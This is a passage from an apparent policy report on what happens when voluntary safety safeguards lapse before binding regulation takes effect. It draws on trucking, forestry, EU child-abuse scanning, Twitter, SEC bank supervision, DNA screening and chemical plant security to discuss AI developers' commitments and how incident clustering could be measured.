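In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finalized strict limits on pollution from new heavy truck engines, starting with the 2007 model year. The limit fell by 90% for soot and by more for nitrogen oxides. The EPA expected the new equipment to add $3,230 to the price of a truck at first, while industry analysts and manufacturers predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000. Trucks already on the road did not have to meet the new limits, so a company could avoid the extra cost by buying early.

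Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, used monthly US sales of the heaviest trucks from 1991 to 2015 to estimate how many trucks companies would normally have bought, given oil prices, economic output, the year and the season. Companies bought roughly 4,000 to 4,500 more trucks than this estimate in each of the seven months before a new standard took effect, and about 4,700 to 5,200 fewer in each of the seven months afterwards. Monthly sales averaged about 14,400. They also cite an earlier study by Lam and Bausell, which found that truck production rose by about 20% in the six months before a 2002 standard.

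Early buying could have either raised or lowered overall air pollution. It put more trucks without the new equipment on the road, but it also lowered freight prices, which should have pushed some of the oldest and dirtiest trucks into retirement. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins could not tell from their theory which effect would be larger.

Others doubt that the standard caused the rush. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New Analysis Shows Truck Manufacturers’ Scare Tactic* attributes the rise before 2007 to other likely causes, including investments companies had postponed. The consultancy ERM (2022) compared heavy trucks with cars and light trucks and found no sign that early buying affected manufacturing jobs around the time of four engine standards, including the 2007 standard.

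Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins considered passenger vehicles as a comparison but rejected them because fuel prices and the economy affect the two markets differently. Sales can also jump without factories hiring more people. The matching rise and fall makes early buying the more convincing explanation, but without a good comparison group, the exact amount of early buying is uncertain.

Doubt about a regulatory deadline can reduce the rush to buy before it. The EPA planned another truck standard for 2027 but announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider its rules. In *EPA's regulatory rollback would weaken 2027 pre-buy* (2025), Clean Trucking expected less early buying as a result. Lockridge reported in *Will We See a Heavy-Duty Truck Pre-Buy in 2026?* (2026) that by January 2026 some trucking companies were considering a small amount of early buying.

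Forest owners in North Carolina could avoid a regulation by acting before it applied to their land. The Endangered Species Act prohibits damage to the habitat of the red-cockaded woodpecker, which lives in old pines. The law was already in force, but it restricted logging only on land where the birds were present. Providing habitat for one colony could cost an owner up to $200,000 in lost timber, according to Resources' *Perverse Incentives and the Endangered Species Act*. Owners could keep woodpeckers from moving in by cutting their pines while the trees were young.

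*Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) tested this with data on more than 1,000 forest plots. Owners were more likely to cut their trees, and to cut them younger, if woodpeckers lived nearby. *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* (Zhang) also found that owners near known or suspected habitat were more likely to cut timber and to clear all the trees at once.

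Not every owner reacted this way. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (Michael, 1998) found the response among industrial landowners but not among other private owners. Lueck and Michael (2004) found it in data from the 1980s but little sign of it in the 1990s. They also found that the act reduced logging in national forests in the Pacific Northwest, where the government owned the land. The incentive to destroy habitat early seems to have mattered most to owners whose business was selling timber.

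### Which conditions hold for AI developers?

These studies concern pollution and forestry, so applying them to AI requires some guesswork. They suggest that companies will take more care if a law is possible but avoidable, if outsiders can see what they do, and if they cannot easily go back on their promises. They also suggest that companies may take less care if safeguards lose them customers, or if they can escape the rule by acting early or differently.

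In the United States, the threat of a federal law looks weak while President Trump opposes one. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that governments may use voluntary agreements as a weak substitute when political opposition blocks a stronger policy. The White House accord of September 2026 may be an example. If so, companies need not fear that breaking it will lead to a law. But the threat could grow quickly after a serious accident, as it did for the chemical industry after Bhopal.

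Competition increases what a firm gives up by keeping a voluntary promise. Anthropic gave both competition and the lack of effective regulation as reasons for dropping its promise to pause. If those were its real reasons, it had more to lose by keeping the promise just as the expected benefit of keeping it had fallen.

AI companies can easily reverse their promises, which is a larger problem for the optimistic theory. Maxwell and colleagues assume that firms cannot undo their voluntary safeguards, perhaps because they have built them into their factories or sold an environmental group the right to dictate how they produce. An AI developer can rewrite its safety framework at any time, so it could make a strong promise to discourage legislation, then weaken the promise once legislators have turned to other issues.

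Frontier AI has one advantage over the chemical industry in that it involves only a few companies. They can agree on common safeguards more easily, and each has more influence over whether a law passes. King and Lenox note that self-regulation worked better in nuclear power, which also had few companies. But nuclear companies faced less competition than US frontier developers do, and they had a regulator that could punish them, which frontier developers lack at the federal level.

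Europe comes closer to the conditions under which Short and Toffel found that companies kept their promises, because the AI Office can check whether a company follows its own framework. It is still unclear how closely the office will monitor companies.

European law also gives developers two extra years to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, which could have encouraged early releases. The benefit was probably smaller than it was for truck buyers, because a truck can earn money for many years, while a frontier model often becomes outdated within months. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins suggest phasing in a standard or rewarding early compliance, so that nobody gains much by acting just before a deadline.

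Developers may be more tempted to keep a model in-house than to release it early. A developer that used its best model only for its own research would be arranging its business so that some rules never applied, as the forest owners did.

California's SB 53 may create a similar incentive to promise less. A landowner who lets pines grow old risks restrictions that a neighbor with young trees avoids. Likewise, a developer that publishes an ambitious safety framework runs a greater risk of being fined for breaking it than a developer with a modest one. A company that expects such a law therefore has a reason to weaken its promises before the law takes effect.

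Anthropic published a separate and reportedly thinner framework for California shortly before the law took effect. This fits the prediction, but it could also reflect an ordinary wish to keep a legal document short. The incentive is weaker in Europe, where the main duties do not depend on what a developer has promised.

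## How can we tell whether incidents cluster in a gap?

Incidents cluster in an accountability gap if more of them happen there than the same amount of activity would normally produce. Yearly totals alone are not enough to show this, because they can rise when firms are busier or more open about their failures, and stay level while firms become more dangerous. Disasters also prompt governments to pass laws, so they tend to come shortly before a law even if the gap made no difference.

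### What a recorded incident depends on

The number of incidents on the public record is the product of four quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × risk × detection × disclosure

Exposure is the amount of risky activity, and risk is the number of incidents per unit of that activity. Detection is the share of incidents that someone notices, and disclosure is the share of noticed incidents that someone makes public. If a gap makes firms less careful, risk rises.

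Suppose Northmoor, the invented AI developer, and its competitors have 100 models in use. The last column shows how many incidents an outsider should expect to find on record after 18 months.

| Situation | Models in use | Yearly incidents per 100 models | Detected | Disclosed | Recorded in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 100 | 5 | 80% | 50% | 3 |
| Exposure doubles | 200 | 5 | 80% | 50% | 6 |
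| Risk doubles | 100 | 10 | 80% | 50% | 6 |
| Risk doubles, disclosure halves | 100 | 10 | 80% | 25% | 3 |
| A reporting law doubles disclosure | 100 | 5 | 80% | 100% | 6 |

An outsider who sees only the total number of reported incidents cannot tell whether a rise came from more activity in the industry, more dangerous models, or companies starting to obey a reporting law. If models cause twice as many incidents while companies report half as large a share of them, the total stays the same.

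A change in oversight can alter any of these quantities. A firm that no longer waits for an outside test may release more models, which raises exposure. Risk may also rise when nobody is monitoring. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, studied US air monitors that ran only one day in six. Satellite data showed that the air was significantly worse on days when the monitors were off.

Disclosure can be low even when the law requires it. Since 2015, Michigan employers have had to report any worker hospitalized for an acute work injury within 24 hours. Reilly, Wang and Rosenman (2022), in *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization*, matched employers' reports with hospital records for 2016 to 2018. Employers had reported 1,260 of the 2,887 known cases, or 43.6%. The true share may be lower, because some cases could be missing from both sources.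 Employers had reported only 27% of the 2,238 workers whom hospitals reported.

### How a reporting law creates a false rise

If a law doubles the share of incidents that are disclosed, the number of recorded incidents will double after the gap even if the actual number stays the same. Someone who took the records at face value would wrongly conclude that the gap was safer.

Recorded workplace injuries also jumped in Türkiye after the country expanded employers' duties to record and report them in December 2012. *Asymmetric impact of the 2012 Occupational Health and Safety Law* (Ekimci Deniz, Töreyin and Akgün, 2026) found an immediate increase of 584 recorded injuries per 100,000 insured workers above the earlier trend. Yearly recorded injuries grew ninefold between 2007 and 2024. Deaths from injuries grew by only 82% while the insured workforce doubled, so deaths per worker fell slightly.

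Ekimci Deniz and colleagues think employers began reporting minor injuries they used to leave out, since work had evidently not become several times more dangerous. But safer workplaces and better emergency care may also have kept deaths down.

Deaths are harder to hide than minor injuries, so they allow a fairer comparison across a change in reporting rules. For AI, the nearest equivalent may be a break-in at another company, which the victim can report even if the developer does not. Counts of minor incidents are less reliable. The transport researcher Rune Elvik, quoted in OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010), warns that a high number of reports could be a sign of a strong concern for safety.

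### How many incidents would be surprising?

If incidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count. When λ incidents are expected, the probability of exactly k is

P(k) = λᵏe^(−λ) / k!

Suppose two incidents are recorded in a normal year, so we would expect three in an 18-month gap. Chance alone would produce six or more in about 8% of such gaps, or one in twelve. A doubling may therefore look alarming even when the underlying rate hasn't changed.

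If exposure doubled during the gap, the expected number of incidents would be six, and the probability of six or more would be about 55%, so observing six would not be unusual.

A real increase in risk can also go unnoticed when there are few incidents. If exposure stayed the same but risk doubled, the expected number of incidents would again be six, with a 45% chance of seeing five or fewer. Anyone who waited for six incidents before raising the alarm would miss the doubling almost half the time.

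Nobody knows the normal rate exactly, which weakens the evidence further. Suppose the estimate of two incidents a year came from six incidents in three years of records, and six more followed in the 18-month gap. If the rate never changed, each of the twelve incidents had a one-in-three chance of falling in the gap, and the chance that at least six did so is about 18%. Incidents can also share a cause, such as a flaw in a widely used model, and occur close together, which makes clusters more common than the Poisson distribution predicts.

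The privatisation of Britain's railways, which began in April 1994, shows how much the choice of measure matters. *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (Evans, 2007) accounts for how far trains traveled and for the long decline in accident rates before privatisation. There were nine fatal collisions, derailments and overruns from 1994 to 2003, compared with about 10.8 if that decline had continued, according to the figures in the OECD report. Death counts alone look like a large cluster, because Access Magazine counts eight rail deaths from 1990 to 1997 and 38 in the first three years under private management.

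Those nine accidents killed 59 people, against an expected 39.6, mainly because one crash, at Ladbroke Grove in London in October 1999, killed 31. A single crash can greatly increase a count of deaths while adding only one to a count of accidents. *Fatal train accidents on Britain's mainline railways* (Evans, 2000) was published shortly after the Ladbroke Grove crash, but its analysis stopped at 1997.

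Nine accidents are too few to show that privatisation was harmless. The standard error of the difference from the expected number was five, so the data could not rule out several extra accidents. Fatal accidents to individuals, such as a person struck by a train, were much more common and give stronger evidence. There were 209, against an expected 319.

### Disasters that cause the law

Carpenter and Sin observe in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) that scholars commonly say new regulation follows a crisis, tragedy or scandal. In the United States, for instance, drug companies have needed approval to sell a new medicine only since the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, which killed more than 100 people, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Anyone who searches the months before such a law for disasters is bound to find one, because the disaster led to the law. This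 is reverse causation, and the approach of the law does nothing to explain the disaster.

The resulting bias can be large. Suppose ten industries regulate themselves, each with a constant risk of about one disaster every 20 years, and governments pass a law for each industry one year after its first disaster. The two years before the law then contain a disaster in all ten industries, whereas two years picked at random would contain one in only about one industry. Disasters therefore appear ten times as common just before regulation.

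The same bias can make the new law look more effective than it is. If a government acts after an unusually bad year, the next few years will probably be better regardless of the law.

Not every law follows a disaster. *Recalibrating risk*, the closing chapter of *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), gives the US Acid Rain Program of 1990 as an exception. It also suggests that some crises, perhaps including Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy, produced no significant new regulation. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which industry leaders supported because they thought unsafe airplanes would hold back their business. Laws like these two are better tests of whether incidents cluster in a gap, because no accident determined their timing.

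Court rulings can help for the same reason. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued a rule on small, powerful magnet sets in 2014, and a court overturned it in 2016. In the Federal Register (2022), the commission estimated that emergency departments treated about 2,300 people a year for swallowing magnets from 2010 to 2013, 1,300 a year from 2014 to 2016, and 2,300 a year from 2017 to 2020. The later rise could not have caused the court's decision. But magnet sales resumed after the ruling, so the increase may reflect more magnets in homes rather than more danger from each one.

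Reverse causation is less of a problem during a grace period, since incidents after a law's adoption cannot have caused that adoption. They can still affect the length of the gap, for example if a government responds to a serious accident by bringing the enforcement date forward.

### Quiet transitions

Balleisen and colleagues chose cases in which new regulation typically followed a crisis, such as an oil spill, a nuclear accident or a financial crash. These cases suited their question of how regulation changes after a crisis, but they cannot show how often weak oversight ends in disaster. Measuring that also requires transitions in which nothing went wrong, and few people write about those.

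Incidents can seem to cluster in gaps by chance if we look only at industries that had many of them. Suppose ten industries each go through an 18-month gap in which three incidents are expected. The chance that at least one industry has six or more is about 58%, even if no gap raises the risk. If only that industry becomes well known, gaps will seem dangerous.

To test whether incidents cluster in a gap, researchers can use the dates of promises and laws to list every transition that meets a fixed definition before looking up any accidents. A famous case can show how a gap contributed to a particular accident, but not how often gaps contribute to accidents.

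### Better comparisons

A stronger study would compare firms or places that entered a gap with others that did not. Suppose incidents per 1,000 models rise from 10 to 16 in a country that enters a gap, and from 10 to 13 in a neighboring country that keeps its oversight. Something that affected both countries, such as more capable models, presumably caused three of the first country's six additional incidents per 1,000 models. The other three are the estimated effect of the gap. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

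The estimate is right only if the two countries would otherwise have followed the same trend. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), which used the method to study an AI coding tool, explains that checking earlier trends and matching similar cases make this assumption more plausible. The assumption would fail if companies in the first country had dropped their safeguards because their models were already becoming harder to control.

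Comparing places that entered a gap at different times helps separate the effect of the gap from the effects of events that hit everyone in the same year. However, a standard regression may use places already in a gap as the comparison for those entering later, and if the effect of a gap grows over time, the result can be badly wrong. Newer methods avoid this problem, but according to *Comparative Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions* (2025), they all assume that a change, once made, lasts until the end of the study. A gap eventually closes, so an analyst would have to end the comparison on the enforcement date or treat the closing as a separate change.

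The methods also assume that people act only to a limited extent in anticipation of a change. That is a serious restriction here, given that truck buyers responded to new engine standards seven months early. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) partly addresses this by setting limits on how large early responses and differences in trend might be, so researchers can check whether their conclusion holds within those limits.

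Such comparisons are hard to make for frontier AI because there are few developers, and the largest sell in both Europe and the United States. A company in a gap under one law may already be careful because of another.

Analysts should fix the gap's dates and the definition of an incident before counting. Otherwise they can move the start of the gap by a few months to include a notable accident. Ekimci Deniz and colleagues chose the dates for their analysis in advance and gave reasons for rejecting four others.

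With enough data, an analyst can include exposure and reporting in the calculation. *Trends in occupational diseases in the Italian agricultural sector, 2004–2017* did this by combining yearly case counts with the number of workers and allowing for a change in reporting criteria in 2008. A similar model for a gap would be

log(expected records) = log(exposure) + a + b × time + c × gap + d × reporting duty

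"Gap" equals 1 during the gap and 0 otherwise, and "reporting duty" equals 1 once the duty applies. A positive c means more recorded incidents per unit of exposure during the gap than the trend would predict. If the duty starts on the same day as the gap, the model cannot estimate their effects separately. If the law that creates the duty also makes firms safer, d will combine the change in reporting with the change in safety. Separating those changes requires an independent measure, such as Zou's satellite data or Michigan's hospital records.

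### Existing studies across industries

No published study appears to have compared incident rates across industries as they moved from voluntary to mandatory safety rules. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a report by the US Transportation Research Board, helps to explain why. It notes that a safety rule's effect is hard to assess when the disasters it targets are rare, and finds that claims about different types of regulation are too often anecdotal.

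The closest research is on privatisation and economic deregulation, which gives firms more freedom over matters such as prices. *Effects of Deregulation on Safety* (Bier, Joosten and colleagues, 2001) examined aviation, railways and British nuclear power to draw lessons for American nuclear plants. According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison, Bier thought it was too soon to tell how new pressures on the US plants would affect their improving safety record.

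The OECD report describes two broader reviews. Elvik found 25 usable studies of transport deregulation and concluded that deregulation did not appear to have harmed safety. Egan and colleagues began with 13,532 potentially relevant studies of privatisation in any industry, but only 11 met their standards. They found no robust evidence that privatisation increased injuries, and wrote that much of the debate had taken place "in an empirical void".

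These results are only mildly reassuring about accountability gaps, because the studies did not test what happens when safety oversight lapses. Elvik notes that governments usually kept their safety rules when they deregulated transport. In the United States, the federal railroad regulator even gained stronger safety powers during the reforms, and the economist Ian Savage attributes part of the fall in deaths to its enforcement. The studies suggest that an industry can go through commercial upheaval without more accidents while safety oversight continues.

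## What happened when voluntary safeguards stopped before binding rules began?

In industries as different as messaging, banking and cosmetics, voluntary safeguards have lapsed before binding rules began. In the cases below, nobody has measured a rise in harm that the gap clearly caused. The best-documented effect is a loss of information after Facebook stopped scanning European messages for child abuse images in December 2020.

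### Scanning messages for child abuse material

Many messaging companies scan for images of child sexual abuse, although EU law has never required them to. Their software compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Other tools look for new images, or for signs that an adult is grooming a child. Companies send what they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearinghouse that passes reports to the police in the country concerned.

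On 21 December 2020, EU rules on the privacy of phone calls and texts began to cover messaging apps and webmail. The rules had no exception for scanning to detect child abuse, which NCMEC called an unintended result. Facebook switched off its detection tools and said it had no option, according to the International Institute of Communications' *Child abuse detection scaled down in face of EU privacy rules* (2020). Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn, Roblox and Yubo kept scanning under the same law.

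The European Commission had proposed a temporary exemption in September 2020, but the European Parliament and national governments did not agree on one until April 2021. The exemption took effect on 2 August 2021, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Applicability of the derogation from ePrivacy Directive*, so the interval lasted just over seven months.

Reports about the EU fell by 46% in the first three weeks and by 58% over the first 18 weeks, according to NCMEC (2022). NCMEC's annual figures allow a comparison with the rest of the world.

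| Measure | 2020 | 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports worldwide | 21,751,085 | 29,397,681 | +35% |
| Reports passed to EU countries | 1,046,350 | 555,831 | −47% |
| Files in those EU reports | 4,265,151 | 1,783,478 | −58% |
| EU share of all reports | 4.81% | 1.89% | −61% |

If EU reports had grown as fast as the world total, NCMEC would have received about 1.4 million in 2021, roughly 860,000 more than it did. A worldwide decline in abuse, or in companies' interest in finding it, can't explain that difference.

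Facebook had submitted more than 90% of the world's reports in 2020, so its decision removed most of the detection at once. The drop therefore does not mean that children in Europe were safer. The abuse presumably continued, and it could even have increased if offenders learned that they were less likely to be detected.

In a later case, the number of reports also depended on how much companies could detect. NCMEC found that reported incidents worldwide fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 29.2 million in 2024, with the largest drop at Facebook. According to the NZ Herald, NCMEC told a US Senate committee that the most likely reason was Facebook's introduction of end-to-end encryption, which prevents a company from reading its users' messages.

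The legal change may not explain all of the 2021 decline. NCMEC campaigned for the exemption, and it acknowledges that many factors can affect its figures. NCMEC's *Briefly*, a policy note on voluntary detection, reports that the decline continued through 2021 even after the exemption took effect. If reports had stayed 58% below their 2020 level until August and then fully recovered, the fall for the year would have been about 34%, not 47%. This estimate is rough because NCMEC measured the 58% against the weeks just before the change, but it suggests that the safeguard did not promptly return once the legal basis was restored.

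Better data from the companies might have settled the matter. The European Commission reported that the companies supplied different kinds of information, which made their figures hard to compare, and it reported the same problem in its second review of the exemption.

### The second lapse in European scanning

The exemption had been extended once, in 2024, and was due to end on 3 April 2026. The Commission wanted to extend it to 2028, while Parliament preferred August 2027 and a narrower scope. Talks with national governments failed, and Parliament then rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026).

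This time Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap, the largest companies, announced the day after the exemption expired that they would keep scanning (Agence Europe, *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*). The exemption returned on 31 July, after a gap of almost four months.

Germany's federal police, the BKA, had warned that tips would fall drastically. *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, gives the BKA's figures from before and after the lapse. In June, the BKA was still receiving more than 500 tips a day from NCMEC. The numbers had dipped slightly, but the BKA said they often fluctuated and that it could not establish a concrete link with the lapse. In 2024, it received 205,728 tips, or about 560 a day, according to the *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche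 2024* (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025).

The figures are too limited to support Meister's conclusion that Europe doesn't need a law permitting voluntary scanning. They cover one country and less than three months, and they depend on companies that chose to accept a legal risk. Those companies relied on other grounds, including their terms of service and the EU's Digital Services Act. *Platforms face EU legal 'gray zone'* (Tar, 2026) reports that lawyers described the companies' position as a "gray area". A court ruling against one of them could have suddenly stopped the scanning.

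The second lapse might have had little visible effect for other reasons. Facebook had already encrypted many of its messages, so it had less scanning to stop. The amount of material was also growing. Reports of new images had increased more than 200-fold in three years because of the misuse of AI, according to EUbusiness' *EU Council renews interim measure to detect child sexual abuse online* (2026). The share of abuse that companies detected could therefore have fallen even though the number of tips stayed nearly level.

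The legal basis for scanning lapsed in both 2020 and 2026, but reports fell sharply only after the 2020 lapse, when the company that supplied most of them stopped scanning. *EU Failure on Child Safety* (2026), by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, still uses that 58% fall to illustrate the danger of a lapse. The German figures suggest that a forecast based on 2020 would have been wrong for 2026.

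Only about half of the tips the BKA received in 2024 concerned something illegal under German law. Opponents of scanning regard the rest as needless intrusions into private messages, many of them sent by teenagers. NCMEC has disputed similar figures from the Swiss police, who said that just under 10% of the reports they received were criminally relevant. NCMEC's analysts estimated that at least 63% of the image-based reports contained graphic abuse material.

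According to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026), the restored exemption does not cover end-to-end encrypted messages and expires on 3 April 2028. The Commission proposed a permanent law in May 2022, and negotiations continue. If they do not finish before the exemption expires, it could lapse again.

### Twitter and the disinformation code

The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation was a voluntary agreement in which online platforms promised to stop people earning money from false stories, label political advertising, work with fact-checkers and report on their progress. Twitter signed a strengthened version in June 2022. Elon Musk bought the company that October, and in late May 2023 the EU's internal market commissioner, Thierry Breton, announced that Twitter had left the code.

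When Twitter left, it knew that a binding law, the Digital Services Act, would begin to apply to it three months later, on 25 August 2023. The act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, including the risk from disinformation. Twitter's exit fits the earlier argument that when a law is certain to arrive, a firm has little reason to keep a promise unless the promise will help it comply.

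Two studies for the Commission cover this period. In August 2023, the non-profit Reset published a study of Russian disinformation campaigns on the major platforms. Reset judged that Kremlin-backed accounts had gained further reach in the first half of the year, particularly because Twitter had dismantled its safety standards. In September, the company TrustLab reported on a test in Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Its researchers searched six platforms for topics that attract false claims and found the highest proportion of disinformation on Twitter.

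Most of the growth Reset described came before Twitter left the code. Under Musk, the company had already cut its safety staff, stopped enforcing its policy on false claims about COVID-19 and removed limits on the reach of Russian state accounts. In February 2023 it submitted a progress report that the Commission criticized for its lack of data. Leaving the code looks like the last step in a months-long retreat.

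TrustLab's results can't separate the effects of the exit from those of the earlier decisions either, because the company measured only once and had no comparable earlier data. Twitter may also have had more disinformation than its rivals all along. Russia's war in Ukraine gave Russian propagandists a reason to be more active on every platform, but that would not explain why Twitter stood out.

The two studies are evidence that disinformation on Twitter got worse while the company was abandoning its safeguards. They provide little evidence on whether the final three months mattered. The Commission did not fine the company, by then called X, under the binding law until December 2025. The €120 million fine concerned misleading verification badges, X's advertising archive and researchers' access to data. It did not settle whether X had done enough about disinformation.

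### The supervision of US investment banks

In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set up a voluntary program to supervise the largest investment banks as whole groups. The SEC already regulated their brokerage subsidiaries, but no law gave it general authority over the parent companies. Joining spared the banks extra supervision of their overseas operations under European rules and let them use their own risk models to calculate how much capital their brokerages needed. Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley all joined.

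In this case, the failures came before the SEC's voluntary program ended. Bear Stearns ran out of cash in March 2008 and sold itself to JPMorgan Chase. Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September, and Merrill Lynch agreed the same day to a sale to Bank of America. Within a week, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies, which put them under mandatory Federal Reserve supervision. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the program on 26 September and said the crisis had shown that "voluntary regulation does not work".

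There was therefore almost no interval after the program ended, because none of its five members was still an independent investment bank without a group supervisor. The worst failures happened before the program closed, so they fall outside any gap measured from the closure to the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010.

The SEC's inspector general found that the agency's supervision of Bear Stearns had failed. SEC staff had noticed the bank's heavy concentration in mortgage securities but had not made the bank reduce it. Bear Stearns had about $33 of assets for every dollar of its own capital, so a fall of roughly 3% in their value would have wiped that capital out. Yet the bank met the program's capital requirement up to its collapse. The SEC had information, a standard and a means of checking, but the standard was too weak and the SEC did not use the information to force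 a change.

Cox blamed voluntary participation, since a bank that disliked its supervisor's demands could leave. The risk of losing banks may have made the staff more cautious about making demands. But firms under compulsory supervision also failed. Regulators seized Washington Mutual, a large savings bank, the day before Cox closed the program. The collapse in house prices damaged nearly every institution that held large amounts of mortgage debt, whether its supervision was voluntary or compulsory.

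Some critics also blame the SEC's 2004 decision to let the banks borrow more, but the US Government Accountability Office later pointed out that several of them had more debt relative to their capital in 1998 than in 2006. The case is better evidence that a voluntary program can hide weak oversight than that danger grows when the program ends.

### Cosmetics registration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) long ran a voluntary register of cosmetics factories and product ingredients. In December 2022, Congress passed a law that made registration compulsory and gave companies a year to comply. The FDA stopped accepting voluntary filings on 27 March 2023 so that it could build the new system, which opened that December. Companies therefore had nowhere to register for almost nine months. The FDA did not enforce the new requirement until July 2024.

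No one appears to have measured whether cosmetics injured more people in those nine months. There is little reason to expect an increase. The old register showed the FDA who was making what, but filing was optional and did not lead to product testing. Consumers and doctors could still report bad reactions, and the agency kept its powers against contaminated products.

Later years are not cleanly comparable, because companies have had to report serious reactions to their products since December 2023. The episode shows that a regulator can close a voluntary program for an ordinary administrative reason, even if no company has lost interest in safety.

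### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Many companies that sell custom-made DNA to laboratories voluntarily check whether an ordered sequence resembles part of a dangerous virus or toxin and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has had a common screening protocol since 2009.

In 2024 the White House published a framework to strengthen this practice. Starting in late April 2025, scientists with federal grants were to buy only from suppliers that followed it. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed that deadline, leaving suppliers without a settled federal standard.

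Unlike Facebook in 2020, suppliers that wanted to keep screening could do so, and members of the consortium had promised to screen before the framework existed. The order mainly removed pressure on suppliers that screened poorly or not at all. Whether any of them relaxed their checks is unknown, because no public body regularly tests them.

In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that they had tested suppliers' checks by placing disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and that 36 had shipped them. Repeating the experiment after May 2025 could show whether screening had got worse, though so many suppliers failed the first time that there was little room for decline.

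Nobody has publicly linked an attack to DNA ordered during the interval. That is weak reassurance, because most experts expect such attacks to happen very rarely, if ever, and an order placed in 2025 might not cause harm until years later.

### Chemical plant security

US chemical plant security is a reverse case, in which a mandatory safeguard stopped and a voluntary one replaced it. From 2007 a federal program required plants with large stocks of dangerous chemicals to guard against theft and terrorist attack. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) approved their security plans, inspected about 3,200 high-risk sites and checked workers' names against a terrorist watch list.

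Congress had to renew the program periodically. The House of Representatives voted overwhelmingly to extend it, but a senator blocked a quick vote, and the authority expired on 28 July 2023. Congress had still not restored it two years later. CISA could advise plants that asked, but it could no longer compel any plant to admit an inspector or fix a fault.

CISA said that more than a third of its past inspections had found at least one gap in a plant's security. If security has not improved since inspections ended in 2023, many such gaps have gone unnoticed. They may have become more common without the prospect of an inspection, or companies may have maintained the fences and cameras they had already paid for, but inspectors could not check because they had lost their right of entry.

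No terrorist attack on a US chemical plant followed the lapse. Such attacks were extremely rare before the program too, so their absence is little evidence that security held up. Other federal rules still required plants to prevent accidental releases, which are much more common, but did not replace the checks on workers' names.

### Why the harm is hard to find

The safeguards that stopped were often also the source of data on the problems they addressed. NCMEC learned about abuse from the companies that scanned for it, and CISA learned about poor security from its own inspections. Outsiders could study Twitter's posts more easily, but the company restricted researchers' access to its data in 2023, while it was loosening its rules.

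The dates when safeguards formally ended did not reliably show when companies changed their conduct. Twitter's retreat was well under way before it left the code, and Bear Stearns collapsed while still a voluntary member of the SEC's program. Google and Microsoft, however, kept scanning European messages through both lapses. A study that compared incidents only before and after each safeguard's official end would place Twitter's decline in the wrong period and miss the banks' failures.

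The effect also depended on how many companies performed the safeguard. Facebook supplied so much of the information about online abuse that its decision to stop halved the European total on its own. Frontier AI development is similarly concentrated, so if one developer stopped testing or reporting, outsiders could lose a large share of what they know.

These cases don't support a general rule that harm increases as soon as voluntary safeguards stop, but they are too few and too different to rule it out. Better evidence would require a measure that continues after the safeguard stops, such as hospital records of injuries from cosmetics or regular test orders placed with DNA suppliers.

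## What happened when rules were adopted but not yet enforced?

Governments sometimes postpone safety laws they have already adopted. A 2008 law ultimately gave US railroads until 2020 to install automatic braking. In the meantime, people died in crashes that the brakes would have prevented, though fewer each year than before the law. The government also gave e-cigarette makers extra years before it reviewed their products, and teenage vaping more than doubled. But most of that rise would probably have happened on the original schedule too.

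Delaying enforcement can leave in place a danger that the rule would have removed. It can also cause new harm if people behave more dangerously because of the delay, for example by starting a risky activity that the rule would have held back. Counting preventable accidents measures only the harm from dangers that already existed. Measuring the new harm requires comparing accident rates before and after the law and looking at what people did with the extra time.

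### Deaths while railroads installed automatic braking

Positive train control (PTC) uses radio and trackside equipment to send a locomotive speed limits, stop signals and permission to enter a stretch of track. If the engineer doesn't respond to a warning, the system applies the brakes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents but cannot regulate, had urged the government to consider such technology since a fatal collision in 1969.

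In September 2008, a commuter train whose engineer had been texting ran a red signal in Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress was already working on a requirement for positive train control (PTC). It passed the law within weeks and gave railroads until 31 December 2015 to comply. In October 2015 it moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that met certain conditions. On 29 December 2020 the industry's regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020), announced that PTC was operating on all 57,536 required route miles.

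A railroad without PTC in 2014 or 2017 was not breaking the law, so those years were a no-rule gap.

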